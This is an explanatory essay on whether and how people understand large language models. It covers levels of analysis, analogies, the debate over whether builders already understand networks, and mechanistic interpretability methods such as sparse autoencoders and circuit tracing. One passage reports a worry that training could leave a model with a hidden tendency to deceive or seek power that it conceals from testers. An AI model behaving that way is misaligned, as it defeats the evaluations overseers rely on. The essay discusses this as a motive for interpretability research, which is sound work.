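# Understanding AI Systems by Mechanism or by Behaviour, and the Analogies Used to Explain Them

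## What it means to understand an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies that build the models know exactly what arithmetic they perform, but researchers disagree about whether anybody understands them. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what would count as understanding a model, so people can agree on every fact and still argue because they mean different things by "understand".

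*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the correct answer was 29. The result is old and is weak evidence about current models, but it is a simple failure to use as an example. Suppose the list has 29 letters and the model gives some other number. Why did it give that answer?

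One might explain why the model answered "30" instead of "29" by saying that the network multiplied and added a very long series of numbers and produced that result, but this is true of every answer the model has given. Another explanation is that developers trained the model to continue text, and people write "30" more often than "29", so the model is more likely to give the more common number. A more demanding explanation would describe the steps inside the network, including whether it keeps some kind of tally or estimates the length of the list and settles on a familiar number. An experimenter might instead run more lists until she could predict which ones the model would get wrong, without studying those steps. All of these explanations can be correct at once, but people disagree about which of them, if any, would leave nothing important to ask.

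### How a language model is made and run

Developers begin with an architecture, a fixed plan for how numbers flow through the program. Most current language models use a plan called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers standing at "it" can pick up something from a noun earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of these models, write the step for one layer, with a rescaling operation left out for simplicity,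 as

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then new h = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the running list of numbers. By the top of the stack, h equals the starting list plus everything that every component has added along the way. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The program computes them afresh for each input.

What each component adds depends on a second set of numbers, the weights (also called parameters), which stay the same from one input to the next. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers find them instead. They start with random weights, feed the model snippets of text and have it predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The model makes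 trillions of these predictions. Developers of chat assistants then adjust the same weights further, for instance by using people's ratings of the answers. Nobody writes down how the model should count letters at any stage, because, according to Barez and colleagues, humans specify how models learn but not what they learn.

The program that runs the finished model turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. It picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

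Developers can read every weight in a model and record every activation. As Quanta Magazine points out, they still cannot readily use those numbers to predict what the model will do with a new prompt. Outsiders often have even less to work with, because the companies behind many of the leading systems keep the weights and training data private and let others see only the outputs.

### Behaviour and mechanism

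Behaviour is what a system does in response to its inputs and surroundings, as far as an observer can tell without looking inside it. A mechanism is a set of parts and the organised causal steps by which they produce what the system does.

Barez and colleagues formalise the contrast by treating a model with fixed weights as a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of outputs. For a language model, it helps to define the output as the next-token probabilities, since the next token is sampled from them afterwards. Behavioural study collects pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set D, which is always a tiny part of X. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Any behavioural claim about the model in general therefore covers far more inputs than were tested, and its value depends on how well the researchers chose D.

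Mechanistic study examines the weights and activations by which f turns x into f(x). For an analysis to count as mechanistic, the survey requires that it engage with the model's internals and support a causal claim by intervening on them. Suppose a researcher finds activations in GPT-4 that rise with the length of the list. This is a correlation, and she must change those activations and see the answer change before she can say that the model uses them to count.

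The notation f(x) specifies the output for each input, but not how it is computed. One program can add two numbers by looking up their sum in a stored table and another by adding digits and carrying, but both compute the same function for the numbers the table covers.

The word "mechanism" is also ambiguous. It can mean the arrangement of attention and MLPs, which every model with that architecture shares. It can also mean the steps one trained model uses for a task such as counting letters. These steps depend on that model's weights. Much of the dispute about whether we understand AI systems is about whether knowing the shared architecture is enough, or whether we also need to know the steps a particular model uses.

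### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr published a scheme that helps to distinguish these, and Ku and colleagues apply it to language models. Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how a physical system carries out that algorithm. The easiest example is an older chess engine, written by hand.

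| Level | Hand-written chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem, and why? | Choose a move that helps to win, under the rules of chess | Predict the next token; developers chose this objective |
| Algorithmic: what representations and steps? | Store the board as 64 squares, look four moves ahead, score positions by counting pieces; the programmer wrote all of this | Whatever representations and procedures training produced |
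| Implementation: in what physical or coded form? | Code running on a particular processor | Transformer arithmetic running on particular chips; developers chose both |

The levels constrain one another only loosely. The programmer can move the engine to a new processor without changing its search, and two engines with the same goal can search in quite different ways. So an opponent who knows only the goal and the processor is missing the useful part, which is how the engine searches. An engine that counts pieces and looks four moves ahead will take a queen offered as bait if the resulting checkmate comes after the fourth move. That weakness is in the search, the middle level, and in a hand-written engine anybody with the source code can find the line that sets the depth to four.

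A trained network contains no such line of code. Its developers defined the training objective and designed the architecture, but they did not write the procedure the network learned. Ku and colleagues draw the same contrast between language models and older AI programs whose rules people wrote explicitly.

Knowing the training objective, however, does not settle what problem the finished model solves on a given prompt. Given the opening moves of a chess game, a model trained to predict text might imitate an average player or work out a good move, and either would fit the objective of predicting the next token. Knowledge of the bottom level, implementation, is also incomplete. When the scheme is applied to networks, this level includes the question of which artificial neurons carry out which steps. Developers know the arithmetic of every neuron, but that does not tell them what job any one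 of them does.

Some of the disagreement about the middle level is only about what "algorithm" means. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how Hamrick and Mohamed earlier applied Marr's scheme to networks that learn to choose actions that earn a reward. They put the learning algorithm at the middle level, and the choice of architecture and software at the bottom. On that reading, people designed all three levels, so none is left to discover. More recent work puts the trained model's own representations and algorithms at the middle level, and researchers have to discover these. Both claims can be true, because the first is about the training process and the second is about the trained model. From here on, "algorithm" means the trained model's own procedure unless the word "learning" comes before it.

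The levels also don't correspond neatly to methods. The counting experiment came from reasoning at the top level. McCoy and co-workers argued from the next-token objective alone that models should do better when the correct output is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. When they tested this, they found, besides the counting result, that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Their argument explains which answers go wrong, but not the steps the model takes. Psychologists have long inferred such steps in people from reaction times, patterns of error and judgements of similarity, and Ku and colleagues propose using several of these techniques on language models. Examining a model's internals may therefore not be the only way to reach the middle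 level.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett classified ways of predicting a system, whereas Marr's levels classify questions about it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, also uses the example of a chess computer, and asks how a human opponent might anticipate its next move.

The machine's opponent could take the physical stance, applying the laws of nature to the machine's physical state and tracing the effects through to the printed reply. This would work in principle but would be hopeless in practice. The physical stance is also the one used to predict breakdowns. She could instead take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. She could do this at different levels of detail, treating the parts as strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors. Finally, she could take the intentional stance, in which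 she ascribes goals and information to the machine, works out the most rational move given those, and expects the machine to make it.

Dennett made no claim about inner life here. The calculation and the prediction are the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its information store. The choice of stance is practical and depends on one's role. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program needs the design stance, and a repairman needs the physical stance.

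He wrote that the best programs of his day had become "too complex for even their own designers" to predict from the design stance. People had written those programs by hand, yet they could not work through the algorithm fast enough to foresee a move. So the fact that a language model's makers cannot predict it does not alone show that anything about it is unknown. But unlike those programmers, they did not write the algorithm their system uses, and they have only a limited ability to predict its behaviour from that algorithm.

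The intentional stance also has limits, as Dennett explained. It assumes that a system's design is close to optimal for its goal, so it fails when the design is weak or the observer ascribes the wrong goal. If we assume, for example, that GPT-4 aims to count correctly and has full information about a list of 29 letters, we predict that it will answer 29. That prediction is wrong five times out of six. The right goal to ascribe is also much less clear for a system trained first to continue text and then to please raters than it is for a chess computer.

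### What an analogy carries

People who lack a direct account of a system often explain it by comparison. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's influential theory of such comparisons, *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), treats an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain, the source (or "base" in her terms), to an unfamiliar one, the target. The hearer pairs up objects in the two domains and carries over the relations among the source objects, but drops most of the objects' own attributes.

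Gentner's main example is "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system", in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron. Hearers apply the relation "revolves around" to the atom, but not "yellow", an attribute of the sun. They also leave out some relations, inferring that the nucleus is more massive than the electron but not that it is hotter. Gentner explains the difference by what she calls systematicity, people's preference for relations that are connected to one another, above all causal ones. Mass belongs to a system in which attraction, distance, mass and orbit all depend on one another, whereas temperature plays no part in that system.

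Analogies are both useful and risky because, once the shared structure is in place, the hearer fills in the target with whatever else belongs to that structure in the source. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, calls these additions candidate inferences and says explicitly that they are not guaranteed to be correct. The hearer still has to check that they are consistent with the mapping and with what is known about the target. The solar-system analogy for the atom fails this check because an electron, unlike a planet, does not have a definite place on a definite path at every moment.

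An analogy can also come to mind for poor reasons. The same entry reports a study in which participants had to write a persuasive argument and could draw on films they had seen. 70% retrieved and used a film when it resembled the situation on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A chat assistant's output looks like a person's writing, so people will think of comparisons with a person whether or not the process that produces the words is similar.

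The hand-written chess engine is a source in this sense. The distinction it illustrates between a task, a procedure and a machine also applies to language models. But the analogy can also lead readers to infer, wrongly, that somebody wrote the language model's procedure.

### Where the views part

Researchers hold roughly four views of what it takes to understand a language model. Some say we already understand these models because people designed the architecture, chose the objective and wrote the training procedure, and that explaining why GPT-4 miscounts requires no deeper kind of knowledge. Others say the explanation lies in the computation that training left in the weights, and must be found there. A third group would study what the system does under well-designed tests, much as one studies an animal or a person. A fourth would study both behaviour and internals, and use each to check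 the other. These groups disagree about whether a complete record of outputs, or of internals, would leave only one possible explanation, and about which kind of study can find a fault that doesn't appear in testing. They also disagree about whether one can explain an answer that changes from run to run because the program draws its tokens at random, and about what one can infer from a wrong answer about the process that produced it. Comparisons with clockwork, parrots and plants are part of the same dispute, because each implies relations that would settle one or more of these points if they held for language models.

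## The view that we already know how these systems work

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that experts already understand neural networks, including language models. They are responding to common remarks such as Matt Welsh's, in the January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", which a later piece on the magazine's website disputed. Guest and colleagues compare such remarks to mysterianism, the philosophical idea that humans cannot understand the mind. They think this idea does not suit a machine that people designed, whether or not it is right about minds.

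### What the builders know

According to Guest and colleagues, we know three things about any such network: its structure, because we designed and built it; its purpose; and the mathematical function we want it to approximate, because we supply the inputs and the target outputs. With most machines, we would say that someone who knew all this and could build another one understood the machine.

Opponents of this view accept nearly all of the argument for it. Gyges's 2025 essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?* mostly answers no, but it grants that the matrices, the training method and the objective are fully known, since nobody could build a network without writing them down as code. In a 2023 passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic similarly said that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but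 not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

Researchers can also look inside the networks. David Bau, a computer scientist who does this, told Persuasion that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons in mice, while researchers like him can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes.

Some models are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) borrows Rudin's distinction between a model too complex for anyone to follow and a model whose owner will not show it to outsiders. One program that courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend is a black box because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests it isn't especially complex. If a company keeps its weights private and people then describe the model as unfathomable, Guest and colleagues have good reason to complain.

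Philosophers sometimes overstate our ignorance too. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports Humphreys as saying that we do not know the relevant details of the algorithm that updates a network during training. Taken literally, this is wrong, because developers write that algorithm.

### From one unit to many

Guest and colleagues' most specific argument starts from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number. Its formula is

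p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s)),

where p is the probability of a yes, μ is the value of x at which that probability is one half, and s sets how gradually the probability rises around that point. Suppose x is the number of hours a student spends revising for an exam, and past results give μ = 10 and s = 2. A student who revises for 10 hours then has a predicted 50% chance of passing, and one who revises for 14 hours has about an 88% chance.

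A unit, or artificial neuron, can multiply each of several inputs by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and put the total through the same S-shaped curve. *Statistical NLP* (2020), a set of course notes, draws logistic regression as a single unit of this kind. Language models mostly use curves of other shapes, and attention works differently, but developers know the arithmetic for both just as well.

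Guest and colleagues argue that mechanistic understanding consists of knowing how a unit works, and that this knowledge carries over from one unit to hundreds or thousands. What has changed over the decades is the amount of data, from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in the image collection ImageNet in 2018, and then to nearly everything people have put on the internet.

However, a network can compute things that no single unit can. The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, calls it the simplest function of true-or-false inputs that a single layer of units cannot compute.

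Write the S-curve as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and let a single unit compute σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b. Read any result above one half as a 1 and any result below it as a 0. Since σ(0) is one half, the unit answers 1 exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive. For XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0: b < 0
- inputs 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
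- inputs 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Because b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is larger, so it is also positive. But the last condition requires it to be negative, so no choice of weights will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

Three units in two layers are enough. Two of them, h₁ and h₂, read the inputs, and a third, y, reads those two:

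h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)
y = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. It needs the curve in the first layer to do this. If h₁ and h₂ passed on their plain sums, y would be computed from a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, just as the output of a single unit is.

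This alone does not refute Guest and colleagues. The limits of a single layer have been textbook material since Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved them in 1969, and anybody who knows the formula for a unit and has the weights can work out what this little network does. But she does need the weights. Here is another network with the same layout:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10)
h₂ = σ(20x₂ − 20x₁ − 10)
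y = σ(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 10)

The other network checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first, and gives the same four outputs as the "not both" network. A builder who knows the layout, the purpose and the four target outputs, the three things on Guest and colleagues' list, still cannot tell which of the two procedures her network uses. The difference matters for inputs other than the original four. With both inputs at 0.5, the "not both" network outputs almost exactly 1 and the other almost exactly 0.

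So the missing knowledge is the trained network's algorithm, Marr's middle level. In a network of three units, a person can choose the weights by hand and work out the procedure from them in a few minutes. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, notes that in 1969 people knew multi-layer solutions existed but had no automatic way to find them until backpropagation made such networks trainable 17 years later. Nobody can work out a procedure from billions of trained weights in the same way.

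Physics offers a precedent for understanding the parts without understanding the collection. Physicists knew how two billiard balls collide long before they could use such collisions to explain why a gas spreads through a room and doesn't gather again in one corner. Statistical mechanics explained this in the nineteenth century without adding any new force between particles. It used quantities such as temperature, which a collection of particles has but a single particle doesn't.

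*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a comparable case, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons. The pattern of connections confines the whole network's activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe it at any moment. A full table of the connections could have 25 million entries, and a person could understand every entry without noticing this. The example shows that there can still be something to learn about a system once every part is known. It provides little evidence about how compactly anyone could describe a language model, because it is a simple linear network that the researchers built themselves.

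It is an open question whether trained networks will ever have a theory like statistical mechanics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training, which it calls "learning mechanics", is emerging. But *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says that no systematic theory yet explains how large networks form internal concepts or why some abilities appear abruptly.

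### Pendulums

Guest and colleagues also argue that every computational system, a class in which they include pendulums and databases, will behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and that experts understand these systems anyway. One example they give is the double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its equations of motion are short and follow from Newton's laws. Two double pendulums released from slightly different positions soon swing in quite different ways, but people don't conclude from this that double pendulums are beyond human understanding.

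This view seems correct as a reply to people who conclude from surprising outputs that networks are mysterious. Dennett's chess programmers could not foresee their own program's moves either.

But predictions of the two systems fail for different reasons. A double pendulum is hard to predict because physicists, who know its equations, cannot measure its starting position precisely enough. Someone with a language model's weights has all the numbers she needs to compute the next-token probabilities for any prompt, but she usually has no account shorter than the computation itself that tells her what to expect and why. Even an expert cannot explain from the architecture and the training objective why GPT-4 gave a particular wrong count for a list of 29 letters, and the pendulum argument does not supply that explanation.

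### Databases

Guest and colleagues allow one exception to their claim that experts understand these networks, which is the data that a model holds in stored or compressed form, whether or not some detail has been lost. They compare a network to a database, and say that both house data and neither embodies an understanding of the world. When a library digitises its documents and adds a search language, the documents' contents remain the part worth understanding, not the paper or the search language. On this view, people who look for hidden algorithms in a language model are studying the storage system instead of the data in it.

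Comparing a model to a compressed database is partly useful. If a model gives an odd answer about an obscure law, its training text is a sensible place to look first. But a database of XOR would store four rows, return the right answer for each, and have no entry for the input pair 0.5 and 0.5. The two small networks reproduce the same four rows but return opposite answers for that pair. The difference cannot come from the data, so it must come from how each network encodes and uses them. The word "compressed" already implies this, because the same data can be compressed in many ways, and each of them is a procedure. Engineers designed and documented the query language of an ordinary database, but nobody designed or documented the equivalent in a trained network.

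Researchers have watched a network change its procedure while its training data stayed the same. In experiments on "grokking", they train a small network on some of the sums in an arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face (9 + 5 = 2). For a long time, the network gets the training sums right and new ones wrong, as it would if it had memorised the examples. Much later, and quite suddenly, it gets the new sums right too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at this point, as though it had replaced a large set of memorised examples with something more compact. Someone who knew only the training data could not tell which stage the network had reached. *Automation Without Understanding* describes how researchers decoded one network trained on such sums, which they could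 do only because they recognised the Fourier structure (a pattern built from waves) inside it. These experiments on small networks don't show how much of a large language model is memorised data and how much is learned procedure, but they do show that we can't simply assume all of it is stored data.

Guest and colleagues also say that networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can only provide correlations. XOR is a hard case for this claim. If the four input pairs are equally common, the right answer is 1 in half of cases whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂, so neither input alone correlates with the answer. A network succeeds by combining them. Broadening "correlation" to cover patterns across several inputs at once makes the claim true, but it then no longer rules out any procedure. Gyges accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but finds the phrase misleading,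 because it tells you almost nothing about the model, just as knowing that a river is water tells you almost nothing about a particular river.

The universal approximation theorem also shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. It establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It therefore doesn't prove that language models do something cleverer than surface statistics, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

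### The sales story

Many people, including experts, say that experts don't understand neural networks. Guest and colleagues think this is false and offer an error theory, which is an explanation of why people believe it. They say that "understanding" is not a technical term in these statements, and that people have co-opted the word for a story that sells AI by making it mysterious. This is plausible for some speakers, because a product that its own makers don't understand sounds powerful.

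Commercial interest can also lead companies to claim that AI is well understood. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm was defending open-source models against advocates of safety rules, who had been citing that problem. Researchers at leading AI companies who study model internals publicly rejected the claim. The site campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, so it has its own reasons for telling the story.

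Marketing did not create the question either. The 2015 neuroscience paper with the six-dimensional network had already asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers know every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history. The purpose was to work out what neuroscientists should do with complete information about a brain if they ever got it. Even if a company profits from making its model seem mysterious, that motive is not evidence about whether anyone can state the algorithm the model uses.

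### The word and the facts

A good part of this dispute is about what "understanding" means. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. The understanding that Guest and colleagues describe is mostly knowledge of how people build and train networks. Researchers who study the internals of trained models use the word only for knowledge of what training produced. Both uses are legitimate. If "understanding" is not a technical term, as Guest and colleagues say, then neither they nor the companies they criticise can dictate its meaning.

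Nobody can tell from the architecture, the objective and the training data which procedure each of the two XOR networks follows, and it seems very unlikely that a network with billions of weights would be easier. Guest and colleagues do not appear to claim otherwise. They concede that networks do things we cannot predict or control, and that a trained model contains something we do not understand, although they call it data. Their opponents accept that we know the mathematics, the training method and the objective, and they should also accept that surprising behaviour proves very little. Not knowing a network's algorithm is no reason to think it is conscious, and Guest and colleagues are right to resist that inference.

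They also maintain that what they call the Leibnizian gap cannot be bridged, even in principle, in either engineered or biological systems. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another, never a perception. They may well be right that nobody will find a thought or a feeling among the weights. But getting from the weights of the XOR network to "at least one but not both" also meant going from parts to a procedure, and that took a few lines.

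Gyges raises the possibility that a large, highly optimised network has no explanation simpler than the network itself. If so, its architecture and weights would be all there was to know, and the people who say we already understand these systems would be close to right. The arithmetic network that researchers decoded shows that a simpler explanation sometimes exists. Only work on trained large language models can show how often they have one.

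## The view that the learned computation must be read from inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out which algorithm it uses. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defends this work on philosophical grounds. It recommends studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, because the network's parts took on their roles during training rather than being assigned them by a programmer.

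They want an account of the network's functional organisation, meaning which components matter to what it does, what each one does, and how they work together. These components need not be the neurons or layers that programmers specified, and one might be a group of neurons spread across several layers.

### Predicting what a system will do in a new situation

Kästner and Crook care about functional organisation mainly because understanding it helps with prediction. People who deploy an AI system need to know how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and someone who knows how its parts work together can reason about those inputs.

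Kästner and Crook say that most research on explaining AI supplies separate tools for separate questions. A popular tool called LIME fits a simple formula to a classifier's decisions to show which parts of the input counted most towards one of them. Other tools would show a rejected loan applicant what change to her application would have got her the loan. Kästner and Crook think these tools are useful, but that no collection of them explains how the system works as a whole.

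Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A tool like LIME would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the apple. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Knowing about these neurons makes the mistake unsurprising and lets us guess that a label reading "piano" on a chair would cause a similar one. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with this weakness to scan for weapons.

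I think the example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

Anyone who thought to put labels on fruit could have found the fault without examining the model's internals, and Kästner and Crook themselves present internal study as a complement to testing. Studying the neurons gave researchers a reason to expect the fault and some idea of how far it would extend.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar case about more serious risks. In TIME's 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*, he said he wanted something "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that because nobody writes a model's mechanisms, nobody can rule out that training has produced a tendency to deceive people or seek power. A model might hide such a tendency from testers, so passing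 their tests would be weak evidence that the tendency is absent. Amodei worried that models were becoming powerful faster than researchers were learning to read them, and set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

These are reasons for wanting to read a network's computation, and they would be just as good if nobody could do it.

### Finding the parts

The clearest early success came from Google's image-recognition network InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and co-workers studied its first five layers. For each neuron, the researchers generated an image that excited it as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed, and some neurons seemed to detect curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. Neurons that respond to small striped patches feed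 neurons that respond to short stretches of line. These feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The arrangement involves about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

The researchers also tried to prove themselves wrong. The neurons might have been detecting only a few particular curved objects, so the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. The neurons responded to those too. The team then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following their own description, and it responded very similarly to the original on the same images. This is good evidence for the description, because a wrong one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

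Researchers have found readable neurons in language networks too. Barez and colleagues write that people inspecting older designs in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Someone trying to explain how a model counts letters might look for something like the line-length neuron.

But many neurons had no single obvious function. InceptionV1 had one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

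Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple picture of how this could work, in which a concept corresponds to a pair of neurons firing together. Here is a version with four neurons:

| Concept | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 and 2 |
| chair | 1 and 3 |
| bread | 2 and 3 |
| river | 1 and 4 |
| anger | 2 and 4 |
| Tuesday | 3 and 4 |

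Four neurons now store six concepts, and each neuron takes part in three unrelated ones. The advantage grows quickly with the number of neurons, because n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. 1,000 neurons could therefore provide 499,500 pairs.

Combinations can be ambiguous, however. A text about a cat on a Tuesday makes all four neurons fire, and so does a text about an angry person in a chair, so the two can't be distinguished by those four activations. If most concepts are absent from most texts, such collisions are rare, and the network can store many more concepts with few errors. In real networks a feature would usually involve many neurons to different degrees, so researchers describe it as a direction in the space of activations.

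Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is happening. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition. Suppose a network has two features, with strengths a and b, and two neurons whose activations are a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, but adding their activations and halving the result recovers a exactly. The neurons are polysemantic, but this is not superposition because the network has only as many features as neurons.

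### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need a way to separate the features again. They train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the first. Let x be the list of d activations at some layer. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b), and then x̂ = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is a list of m candidate features with m much larger than d, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity small, averaged over many activations:

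‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The other term grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers also limit the size of the columns of D, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and D huge. In the four-neuron example, d is 4 and m would be 6. When neurons 1 and 2 fire, the autoencoder could represent this with a separate entry for each neuron, but a single entry for "cat" gives a smaller penalty.

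Researchers then name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic applied the technique to Claude Sonnet, then its second most powerful model, and found millions of features. One of them seemed to represent unsafe code. TIME reports that when the researchers boosted it, Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug, and when they suppressed it, Claude wrote harmless code. They could do this by adding or subtracting the feature's column of D while the model ran. The resulting change in Claude's output is stronger evidence of what the feature represents than its name alone.

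Enthusiasm for these maps of features did not last. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model were getting different results, and features were proving less specific than their names suggested. One that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. Some common measures of success also do not distinguish trained networks from networks with random weights. A feature's name is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and the Claude Sonnet experiment shows one way to test it.

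### Tracing a circuit

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to find out which features cause which others, and even a perfect list of features would not show this. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported on two Anthropic papers from March 2025 that attempted it. One of them, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

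The researchers first built a replacement model, a simplified stand-in for the original that uses components called transcoders in place of the MLPs. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using a small number of active features, so it can replace a step of the computation. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the activations it receives. For each prompt they studied, the researchers also kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction for the transcoders' errors.

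With these things fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum:

input to feature t = Σ (activation of feature s × weight from s to t) + corrections and constants,

where the sum runs over the earlier features s. The researchers can read off how much each earlier feature contributed. They discard the small contributions, group features with similar meanings, and draw the rest as a graph with arrows from the prompt to the answer.

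The model completed one prompt, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with "Austin". At least two different computations could have produced this same output. The model might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text, where the two names often occur together.

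In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

One can test this by removing the Texas features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input to the "Austin" features is 5, of which 3 comes from the Texas features, 1.5 from the features for naming a capital, and 0.5 directly from Dallas. If the graph is right, removing the Texas features should reduce the input to 2, and the model may then output another word. If the model were relying on the shortcut, removing them should make little difference.

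In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and replaced them with California features recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model now answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". The two-step explanation predicts both answers, while a stored link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect either. Because the researchers made the change in the original model, the result can't be a quirk of the replacement model.

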